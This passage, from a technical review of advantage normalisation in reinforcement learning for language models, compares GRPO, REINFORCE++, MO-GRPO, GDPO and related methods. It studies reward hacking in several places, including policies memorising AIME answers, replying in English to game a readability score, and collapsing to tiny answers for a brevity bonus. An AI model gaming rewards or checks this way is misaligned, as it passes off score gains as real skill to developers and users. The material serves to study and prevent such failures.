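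Centring rewards within each group but dividing by the batch's standard deviation offers less protection than GRPO against an exploit with a huge reward. Suppose a batch has 256 groups of four answers, ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and one answer scores 100 through an exploit. Under GRPO, that answer's advantage is 1.73, the maximum for a group of four. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead raises it to about 26 and shrinks the other groups' advantages to less than a third of their usual size. Hu and colleagues also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would limit this problem if the range is narrow enough.

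If the answers to every prompt are nearly tied, the batch's spread can also be small, and dividing by it magnifies all the gaps by the same factor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that many implementations compute these statistics over small parts of a batch, which makes them noisy.

### Do per-prompt statistics invite reward hacking?

Hu and colleagues make three arguments against GRPO's normalisation. They prove that its advantages are biased, warn that the advantages become very large when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, and argue that the policy learns to beat other answers to the same prompt instead of becoming "globally good". According to *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques, their position is that too much optimisation within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking, especially when the answers are similar.

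The proof assumes normally distributed rewards and shows that an answer's average advantage after division differs from its exact advantage. By this standard, dividing by the batch's spread is biased too, because in a large batch it turns an exact advantage $\epsilon$ into $\epsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread. The important difference is that a group's spread depends on the rewards it divides. An unusually high reward increases the spread, so the answer's advantage is smaller than it would be with a fixed divisor.

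Near-ties are a smaller problem than the second argument implies. An advantage in a group of $G$ answers cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for eight answers, however close the rewards are.

The third argument does not hold for the baseline, because replacing the group mean with the batch mean changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. Both methods therefore reinforce the same exploits.

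In their main experiment on reward hacking, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model built from about 700,000 human comparisons. They evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests in which another language model judges the answers.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Baseline | Divisor | Arena-Hard score | Length in tokens |
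|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean | Batch spread | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group mean | Group spread | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Other answers | None | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | Greedy answer | None | 45.1 | 805 |

Under GRPO, reward and KL divergence from the starting model both rose quickly. Under REINFORCE++, reward rose more steadily, with much less KL divergence. Hu and colleagues infer that GRPO was hacking the reward model and connect this to longer answers.

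KL growth is weak evidence of reward hacking when the methods differ, and Arena-Hard, the more independent measure, shows almost no difference between the two. GRPO's answers were about 3% longer, but the other methods' results do not suggest that a per-prompt baseline or dividing by the group's spread explains this. ReMax uses a per-prompt baseline and produced the shortest answers, while RLOO does not divide by the group's spread and produced the longest.

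GRPO and REINFORCE++ also differ in centring, scaling and the number of answers per prompt, all at once. The scaling alone could explain some of the faster KL growth. In the example with prompts A and B, the one-point gap between the exploit and the honest answer becomes 2.31 under GRPO but only 0.28 under basic REINFORCE++, because the offsets inflate the batch's spread. Both methods push towards the exploit, but at the same step size GRPO pushes about eight times as hard.

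Real offsets would usually have a smaller effect. Given the between-prompt shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured on HelpSteer, the spread across the batch would be roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times the typical spread within a prompt.

Basic REINFORCE++ and GRPO also apply the KL penalty differently. REINFORCE++ subtracts it from the reward before normalising, so the division rescales both. GRPO rescales only the reward, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward whenever the group's standard deviation is below one. To show that GRPO's normalisation causes hacking, an experiment would need to compare runs of the two methods at equal reward and find lower quality under GRPO.

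In their second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME competition, rewarding correct answers. They tested it on the 2025 questions.

| Method | 2024 questions (training) | 2025 questions, one attempt | 2025 questions, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

The GRPO policy appears to have memorised the training answers, which is close to reward hacking because its score rose without a matching improvement in mathematics. The result for one attempt is weak evidence about REINFORCE++, since 2.5% is less than one question in thirty, but the gap with 16 attempts is much more striking.

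Both methods sampled several answers per prompt, so this comparison is cleaner than the first. But the centring and scaling changed together, and GRPO had fitted the training questions much more closely by the end. Dividing by the group's spread gives rare correct answers extra weight, which may have helped GRPO memorise the hard questions sooner. Comparing the policies when both scored 71% in training would show whether GRPO generalises worse or simply trained further. The test also used only thirty questions, far fewer than normal training, so its results are more informative about extreme overfitting than about ordinary RLHF.

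### Tests that change only the divisor

Two larger projects kept the group mean as the baseline and compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by a spread computed over many prompts, and not dividing at all. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, found no significant difference among the three in evaluation performance or in how quickly answers grew longer. Mistral chose to normalise over minibatches, the subsets of a batch used for individual updates.

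Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, and they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. All three options performed similarly. The team chose the batch's spread for their recipe, ScaleRL, because it was "marginally better" and theoretically sound. More generally, they found that normalisation mainly affects how efficiently training uses computing power and has little effect on the performance it eventually reaches.

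Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL as independent support for REINFORCE++, but it supports only the variant that keeps the group mean. They also cite *Part I* as independent confirmation that using the batch's spread works better, but one of its authors has the same name as their own first author, Jian Hu. A third study they cite, DLER, reports a clearer difference. According to Hu and colleagues, when training cut off overlong answers, accuracy declined with group normalisation but stayed stable with batch normalisation.

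In their own test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems with Python tools. The variant with a group mean averaged 24.1% over five benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025 (27.2% against 21.9%), and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. The variant also used a different formula for the KL penalty, so the divisor may not explain the whole gain.

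The small differences in ScaleRL are less surprising given that its problems are graded pass/fail. In a group of 16 answers with both passes and failures, the standard deviation of the reward lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it can weight one prompt at most about twice as heavily as another. The standard deviation of a learned reward model's scores has no such lower limit, so dividing by it can distort the weights much more when answers score nearly the same.

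Magistral's reward comes closer to that case. It gave 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, with further adjustments of up to 0.1 for length and language. A group of correct answers could therefore differ only in these small adjustments, and dividing by the group's spread would magnify the differences. If the ablation used this reward, its finding on length is some evidence that the magnification did little harm there. But neither project trained on a learned reward model or measured reward hacking directly.

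## What happens when the reward is a sum of several scores?

When the reward is a sum, each score's influence on training depends on both its assigned weight and how much it varies within a group. If every answer in a group gets the same main score, dividing by the spread makes even a tiny bonus count as much as a large one. If all the scores vary, the one that varies most can outweigh the others. Normalising each score separately prevents this, but it also magnifies scores that hardly vary. Even without dividing by the spread, the policy can learn to collect an easy bonus instead of doing the task.

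### Why developers add scores

Magistral's reward is typical in making small adjustments for formatting, length and language. A correctness check doesn't measure an answer's length or a program's speed, so developers score these separately. An agent that fails nearly every task learns almost nothing from a pass/fail reward, so they also add bonuses for intermediate steps to give it feedback from the start. These bonuses usually have small coefficients so that they cannot outweigh the main score.

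### How the coefficient cancels

Suppose every answer in a group fails the main task and gets the same main score $C$. Answer $i$ also earns a bonus score $u_i$, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, so its reward is $r_i = C + \lambda u_i$. Dividing by the spread then cancels $\lambda$, just as it cancels the size of a bias when answers are equally good. With $s_u$ for the spread of the bonus scores, GRPO's advantage is

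$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(u_i - \bar u)}{\lambda s_u + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{u_i - \bar u}{s_u}.$$

If one of four wrong answers earns a bonus of 0.01, per-prompt normalisation gives it an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if it were the only correct answer. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages of 0.0075 and −0.0025.

The same happens when every answer succeeds, so a bonus turns groups that would otherwise be silent into groups that train only the bonus.

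The cancellation fails if $\lambda s_u$ is not much larger than $\varepsilon$, or if something else in the group varies more than the bonus. If one answer in eight is correct, the spread is about 0.33, and a bonus of 0.01 separates two wrong answers by only 0.03 in advantage. If every answer in the group fails, an all-or-nothing bonus separates the answers that receive it from those that don't by at least 2. The bonus therefore matters most on prompts that the policy almost never solves.

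### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this effect in agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Success earned 10 points, failure earned none, and each invalid action lost 0.1. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, and a rule gave the prediction a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent received an extra reward of $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Over an episode these terms add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is at most 1% of the reward for success.

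The bonus nevertheless destroyed the policy. The table gives the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six evaluations in training.

| Prediction reward | Division by the group's spread | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | Yes, but with all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |

The collapsed policy predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps of every episode and almost never completed a task. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

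The training software computed the spread over all the steps in a group, up to 200, so advantages could be much larger than if it had used the four whole episodes. In groups where every episode failed, advantages reached 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the spread. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 made no systematic difference. The largest advantages stayed between 7.2 and 9.1, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%.

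The sweep alone does not show whether the division amplified the prediction reward or the penalty for invalid actions. The penalty also varies within failed groups, and if it accounts for most of the spread, the advantages again hardly depend on $\lambda$. But runs with the penalty and no prediction reward never collapsed, which suggests that the division amplified the prediction reward. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ also avoided collapse with the same reward, and none of them divides by the group's own spread.

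Amplifying a random bonus with the same variance, which the policy could not exploit, still lowered the success rate to 23.4%, though it did not cause a complete collapse. Turning off the division did not restore a policy that had already collapsed, probably because there were no successes left to reinforce.

The study is a single-author preprint on one family of models, with only one run for most conditions, so small differences, such as 51.6% against 52.6%, mean little. The collapse is much harder to attribute to chance, since it occurred in eleven runs across different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes.

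### A filter that lets failed groups through

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then draws more prompts to fill the batch. Some training software lets developers choose which quantity this filter checks. If it checks the total reward, a group in which every answer fails can still pass, because even a small bonus can give the answers different totals.

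Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages". To produce them deliberately, Yu gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 points from every answer according to its length, so among wrong answers, the shortest scored highest. Training lasted 40 steps, with five answers per prompt.

| Task and model size | Divides by spread | No filter | Filter on total reward | Filter on correctness |
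|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Yes | 8.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | No | 71.8% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| MATH, 7 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| MATH, 7 billion | No | 67.5% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

The smaller model started at about 71.5% on GSM8K. When training collapsed, answers shrank to a few tokens. The first row averages four runs per condition, but the others show single runs.

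Yu then repeated the test with DAPO's own training code, changing only what the filter checked. When it checked correctness, the filter removed so many groups that 29 of the 40 steps needed extra prompts, and accuracy reached 76.3%. When it checked the total reward, no step needed extra prompts, and accuracy fell to 16.0% without any error message. DAPO's published settings use correctness, so the risk comes from changing that setting.

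Whether amplification causes a collapse also depends on the bonus. In single runs, rewarding the longest wrong answer, or wrong answers in the expected format, did not cause a collapse within 40 steps. The model can increase either bonus and still write out a full solution, which it cannot do when rewarded for extreme brevity. The risk also depends on how difficult the problems are for the model. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of GSM8K had at most one all-fail group in a batch of 32, so it had little exposure to amplification.

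### When one score drowns out the others

The opposite failure occurs when all the scores vary but one varies much more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how strongly each score correlates with the advantage. For uncorrelated scores with spreads $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and very large groups,

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{s_k}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + \dots + s_K^2}}.$$

With spreads of 1 and 5, the scores' correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score has almost no effect on training. Dividing by the group's spread doesn't cause this imbalance, because it multiplies the whole total by one number. Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's mean, has the same correlations. The scale of a learned reward model is often a by-product of its training, so a plain sum can give scores very unequal influence that no one intended.

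MO-GRPO normalises each score within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}.$$

Two uncorrelated scores then both have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training models to translate English into readable Japanese. One score, BLEURT, estimates translation accuracy, and the other measures readability. Readability varied more within groups. A separate language model, whose judgements did not enter the training reward, compared the results with the original model's translations. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

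| Training | Translation accuracy | Readability | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The policy trained with GRPO had learned to answer in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. A similar exploit appeared in a Chinese version of the task, where the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

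This is clear reward hacking, but per-group normalisation was not the only way to prevent it. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, all three methods did so in about 1% of cases, and the judge's preference for MO-GRPO over GRPO shrank to 74.0% against 71.5%. Dividing each score by a fixed spread, estimated in advance from other translations, also prevented hacking in the Japanese task. The researchers conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than computing it separately for each group. A fixed scale, like the batch's spread, keeps small gaps between scores small, though the right scale can differ between kinds of text.

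### Totals of one and two

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) proposes almost the same remedy for a different problem. Suppose the reward is the sum of two pass/fail scores, and each of two groups has two answers. The first answer in each group fails both checks. The second answer passes one check in one group and both in the other, so the totals are (0, 1) and (0, 2).

| Totals | Centring only | GRPO | Each score normalised separately |
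|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| (0, 2) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although passing two checks is a bigger achievement than passing one. Normalising each score separately preserves the difference because each score contributes its own ±1. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also preserves it. GDPO adds the normalised scores and then divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch, so the advantages do not grow with the number of scores.

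Separate normalisation preserves fewer distinctions than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. They state that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages although their totals are equal. But the second score is one minus the first, so with equal weights the normalised scores cancel and every advantage is zero.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. Correctness earned between −3 and 3 points, and the right format earned 1. The results are averages over five runs:

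| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training. Correctness, with a range six times as wide, may also plausibly have outweighed the format score. GRPO's division gives format full weight whenever the answers in a group are equally correct, so the cancellation that ruined Wang's agents may be how this model learned its format. If so, the cancellation is useful when the bonus rewards something that developers want and that doesn't interfere with the task.

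GDPO also did better than GRPO on mathematics when the reward included a bonus for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on AIME and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of its answers, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for GRPO. The original model scored 29.8%, so GDPO made the answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Papers from other groups also use GDPO, including *APE* (2026) for rewriting image prompts and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for search agents.

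### What separate normalisation costs

Normalising each score separately extends the near-tie problem to every score. Suppose one of four answers is correct, and another has a style score of 0.501 while the other three have 0.500. After normalisation, the correct answer gets 1.73 for correctness and the other three get −0.58. The answer with the slightly higher style score also gets 1.73 for style, and the other three get −0.58.

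| Answer | GRPO on the sum | Each score normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, style 0.500 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| Wrong, style 0.501 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Wrong, style 0.500 | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, style 0.500 | −0.58 | −1.15 |

When each score is normalised separately, a lead of 0.001 in style counts as much as being correct. A reward model's slight preference for some phrase can therefore receive full weight, even in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When GRPO normalises the sum instead, the correct answer's large lead keeps the style score's influence negligible.

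A small coefficient inside the reward doesn't limit a score's influence, because normalising the score cancels the coefficient in every group where the score varies. Developers have to apply the weight after normalising, as GDPO allows: $A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{ik}$, where $A_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s normalised score on component $k$. This limits a bonus's influence but doesn't distinguish a real difference from a trivial one. When Wang normalised the prediction reward separately and then multiplied it by $\lambda$, two runs avoided collapse but reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matched runs without the bonus.

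### When the sum itself favours the shortcut

Li and colleagues describe a failure that doesn't require division. They call a rule for combining scores symmetric if swapping the scores leaves the total unchanged, as in a plain sum. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a quick guess is always short but correct only 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, the honest attempt earns 1.01 points on average and the guess earns 1.10. The policy therefore learns to guess, and no baseline can change this, because guessing has the higher expected reward.

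Their theorem applies to a simplified model in which the shortcut always earns the auxiliary score and the honest attempt sometimes fails. Under any symmetric rule that rewards satisfying one score alone, GRPO's expected updates lead to the shortcut from every starting point. The proof also covers Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient, but not MO-GRPO, which in their calculations sometimes keeps the honest behaviour when the two scores are more compatible.

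But all three methods collapsed in the experiments. The table shows how many problems a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved in at least one of four attempts, after training with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers.

| Training | Solved, brevity bonus | Mean length in tokens | Solved, negative-answer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
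| GRPO on the sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Dr. GRPO on the sum | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

How far the bonus's weight must be reduced depends on the prompt. If no answer can earn both scores, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $\rho$ earns $\rho$ on average, while the shortcut earns the bonus's weight $w$. Even with centring alone, $w$ therefore has to be below $\rho$, so a weight of 0.1 is too high on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. Dividing by the spread makes this worse, because the weight cancels out whenever no answer in the group is correct. With the negative-answer bonus, a weight of 0.1 was safe for the 4-billion-parameter model, but every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led a 1.7-billion-parameter model to give almost only negative answers.

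Li and colleagues' defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the bonus only when the main task succeeds:

$$R = R_{\text{main}}\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct, short answer 1. A group of wrong answers now has identical rewards, so the division has no bonus to amplify. The credit for correct, long answers also matters. Training collapsed too under a rule that rewarded only correct, short answers, with 21.9% of problems solved. This collapse probably happened because a quick guess is occasionally right.

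Liu and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by giving their length bonus only to correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Halving the weight of the ordinary length bonus had little effect on answer length.

The gate needs a trustworthy main score. Li and colleagues select it by training briefly on each score alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. This picked correctness in all their tests, where the auxiliary scores moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But a score that the policy cannot influence would also cause little movement, so the test does not show that a score measures what developers want. If the correctness checker accepts an exploit, the gate rewards that exploit and may add the bonus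 as well.

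## How does normalisation interact with a preference for long answers?

Answers can grow longer during training because the reward favours length, or because the loss penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. Per-prompt centring fixes neither problem. It removes the extra reward shared by a prompt's answers when they are all long, but leaves the reward gap between longer and shorter answers to the same prompt unchanged. The second problem arises because many training programs divide each answer's loss by its length after computing the advantage. Adding a length penalty to the reward can backfire, because dividing by the spread of the group's rewards can make even a tiny penalty the main thing the policy learns.

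### A bias of 0.002 points per token

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every token, whether or not it improves the answer. The policy writes two equally good answers to an essay prompt and two to a factual question.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Undeserved reward | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1,200 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Essay | 900 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Factual question | 400 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
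| Factual question | 100 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Centring removes the 1.6 points by which the essays outscore the factual answers. On each prompt, however, the answer with 300 extra tokens still gains 0.6 points from its length, so the shorter answer scores higher only if it is more than 0.6 points better in other respects. If the two are otherwise equally good, the starting model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal KL-penalised policy gives the longer one 99.8% of the time.

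Dividing by the spread as well gives the two answers +1 and −1, and a bias of 0.00002 per token would give the same result. Training depends on how reward varies with length among answers to the same prompt, and a correlation over a whole dataset can be a misleading measure of this.

### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent progress came from length. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). Across sets of eight generated answers, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. If each set answers a single prompt, as seems likely, centring does not change these correlations.

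The training data favoured length much less strongly, with the longer answer preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs. But the reward models learned little from most pairs, and the longer answer had mostly won in the pairs they predicted confidently. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually favoured the longer answer.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, whose value function already supplies a per-prompt baseline. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain in reward within each bin. These gains made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The rest came from answers shifting into longer bins.

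One attempted remedy for long answers was reward scaling, which subtracts a running mean of the batch's rewards and divides by a running standard deviation. On WebGPT, it cut the average length to 128 tokens but also lowered reward from 0.25 to −0.05. Shifting and scaling all rewards by the same amounts can't change which of two answers scores higher, so the WebGPT policy had probably just optimised the same reward less. On Stack, reward scaling shortened answers by only 8 tokens.

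A longer answer may contain more useful information, so length isn't always an exploit. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Language-model judges preferred these policies' answers to the starting model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons, and to those from ordinary PPO in 43% to 48%. The judges may also favour long answers, so the result doesn't show whether the answers were more useful or only looked more thorough.

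### ODIN and the choice of baseline

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with ReMax, the variant of REINFORCE that uses the reward of a greedily decoded answer as its baseline. They trained policies under many settings and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting model. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, they compared the methods by the best score each reached at a given length.

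No setting reliably solved the problem. A stronger KL penalty limited length but lowered the score. Stricter PPO clipping gained about 2.5 points, though the pattern was less clear when the reward was also capped. Reusing each batch of answers for more updates tended to make answers longer. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward helped both algorithms, but less than changing the reward model did.

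Their reward model, ODIN, has two outputs that add up to the score used for predicting preferences. With $L(y)$ for the length of an answer and $\rho$ for correlation, training adds the loss

$$\big|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, L)\big| - \rho(r_{\text{length}}, L),$$

which pushes the length signal into one output and out of the other. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. This brought the correlation with length down to −0.03, and accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed (69.2% against 70.1%). At most lengths, policies trained on it scored higher under both PPO and ReMax. Between these two ways of estimating the expected reward, then, the choice mattered less than the reward model.

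ODIN probably still favoured longer answers to some extent. When people preferred the shorter of two answers, ODIN scored it higher only 45% of the time, up from 39% for the ordinary reward model. When people preferred the longer answer, ODIN scored it higher 82% of the time. One possible reason is that the loss computes the correlation between reward and length over a batch of answers to many prompts. A negative correlation across prompts could then offset a positive correlation among answers to the same prompt.

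### The right length depends on the prompt

Removing every effect of length also discards real preferences. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that someone who asks for a simple explanation of a topic may want detail, while someone with a narrow factual question wants a direct answer. Their reward model, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two outputs and adds a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

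$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + p(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y).$$

$p(x)$ depends only on the prompt, but it multiplies a quantity that differs between answers instead of adding the same amount to every answer's reward. Centring therefore preserves its effect.

On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model matched human preferences on 62.2% of pairs, ODIN on 57.9% and ALBM on 63.2%. In GPT-4o's comparisons after PPO training, the ALBM policy beat the ordinary one on 37% of prompts and lost on 28%, with ties on the rest. The ALBM policy's answers were shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. The ODIN policy gave even shorter answers, at 206 tokens, but lost slightly more often than it won.

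Bu and colleagues also report that ODIN made more errors on "length-sensitive" data, but they defined this category by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A model that favours length will, almost by definition, do well on pairs where people chose the longer answer, so this result is weak evidence about prompts. Better evidence comes from four online forums, where ALBM's reliance on length followed the strength of the human preference more closely than the other models' did. Bu and colleagues also note that length hacking did not appear with every model and dataset they tried. The comparisons of REINFORCE++ and Magistral described earlier also found only small differences in length between normalisation methods.

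### When the loss favours long wrong answers

Answers can also get longer when the reward measures only correctness. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length $|y_i|$, so each token's update has weight $A_i/|y_i|$, ignoring clipping. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, identified this division as a source of bias.

Take a group of four with one correct answer, using centring without division by the spread:

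| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token, own length | Weight per token, fixed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | +0.75 | +0.00150 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong | 250 | −0.25 | −0.00100 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.25 | −0.00050 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |

The three wrong answers are equally wrong, but the shortest one's tokens get four times the penalty of the longest one's. A policy that cannot solve the problem can therefore reduce its per-token penalty by writing more. Among correct answers, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement.

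Averaged over groups, the update is the ordinary policy gradient for an altered reward, $(r - \bar r)/|y|$. The baseline now affects the expected update as well as its noise, because $\bar r/|y|$ depends on the answer. Wrong answers, which have reward 0, would have no weight if the baseline were zero, but a positive baseline gives them a penalty that shrinks as they get longer.

This bias need not make answers longer on average. Centred advantages sum to zero, so the pressure to shorten correct answers can offset the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. If length and correctness were unrelated, a change that lengthened all answers alike would be neither encouraged nor discouraged. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO for a similar reason, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of tokens. The clearest sign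 of the bias is therefore that wrong answers get longer while correct ones do not.

Liu and colleagues found this kind of growth when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. Answers grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Once progress slowed, GRPO's answers kept growing and Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the spread of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

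Other evidence also links longer outputs to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. In a small test on 100 GSM8K problems, *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports that early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens but left correct ones at 212. The effect on accuracy seems smaller. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Dr. GRPO's loss to repeat its experiments on learning from only right or only wrong answers, and the performance trends stayed the same.

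The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found all of them divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect the practice came from pretraining, where every training text has the same number of tokens, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant. Their correction is to divide by a constant here too, such as the maximum answer length.

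### Shared opening words and the optimiser

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that dividing by length also affects words that can't explain any difference in reward. Suppose all four answers in the table begin with the same sentence. With equal weights, the pushes on that sentence cancel, because the advantages sum to zero. With GRPO's weights they add up to

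$$0.00150 - 0.00100 - 0.00050 - 0.00025 = -0.00025,$$

so training discourages the opening. If the correct answer had 250 tokens instead of 500, the sum would be +0.00125 and training would reinforce it. Either way, the push reflects the lengths of the answers, not the merits of the opening. Early words steer everything that follows, so such a push could spread to the rest of the answer. When only some answers share an opening, their advantages need not cancel even with equal weights, and the remaining push is then useful information about which opening works better.

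Most of these projects use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by 100 therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged. Fontana and colleagues prove this in the same paper, assuming that a small constant in AdamW's formula is negligible. That constant is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement-learning programs use $10^{-5}$, which may be too large when gradients are small. With a KL penalty, scaling the reward changes the balance between the reward and the penalty.

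Dividing by a batch spread that hardly changes during training would therefore have little effect under the same conditions, unlike dividing by a value that differs between groups or answers.

The other claim is that momentum can carry a policy further past PPO's clipping limit even after clipping has reduced the current gradient to zero, because AdamW keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier gradients. Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, since these methods also work with one update per batch, where clipping never takes effect. That doesn't show whether clipping is needed when training makes several updates on the same answers.

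### Penalties that take over a group

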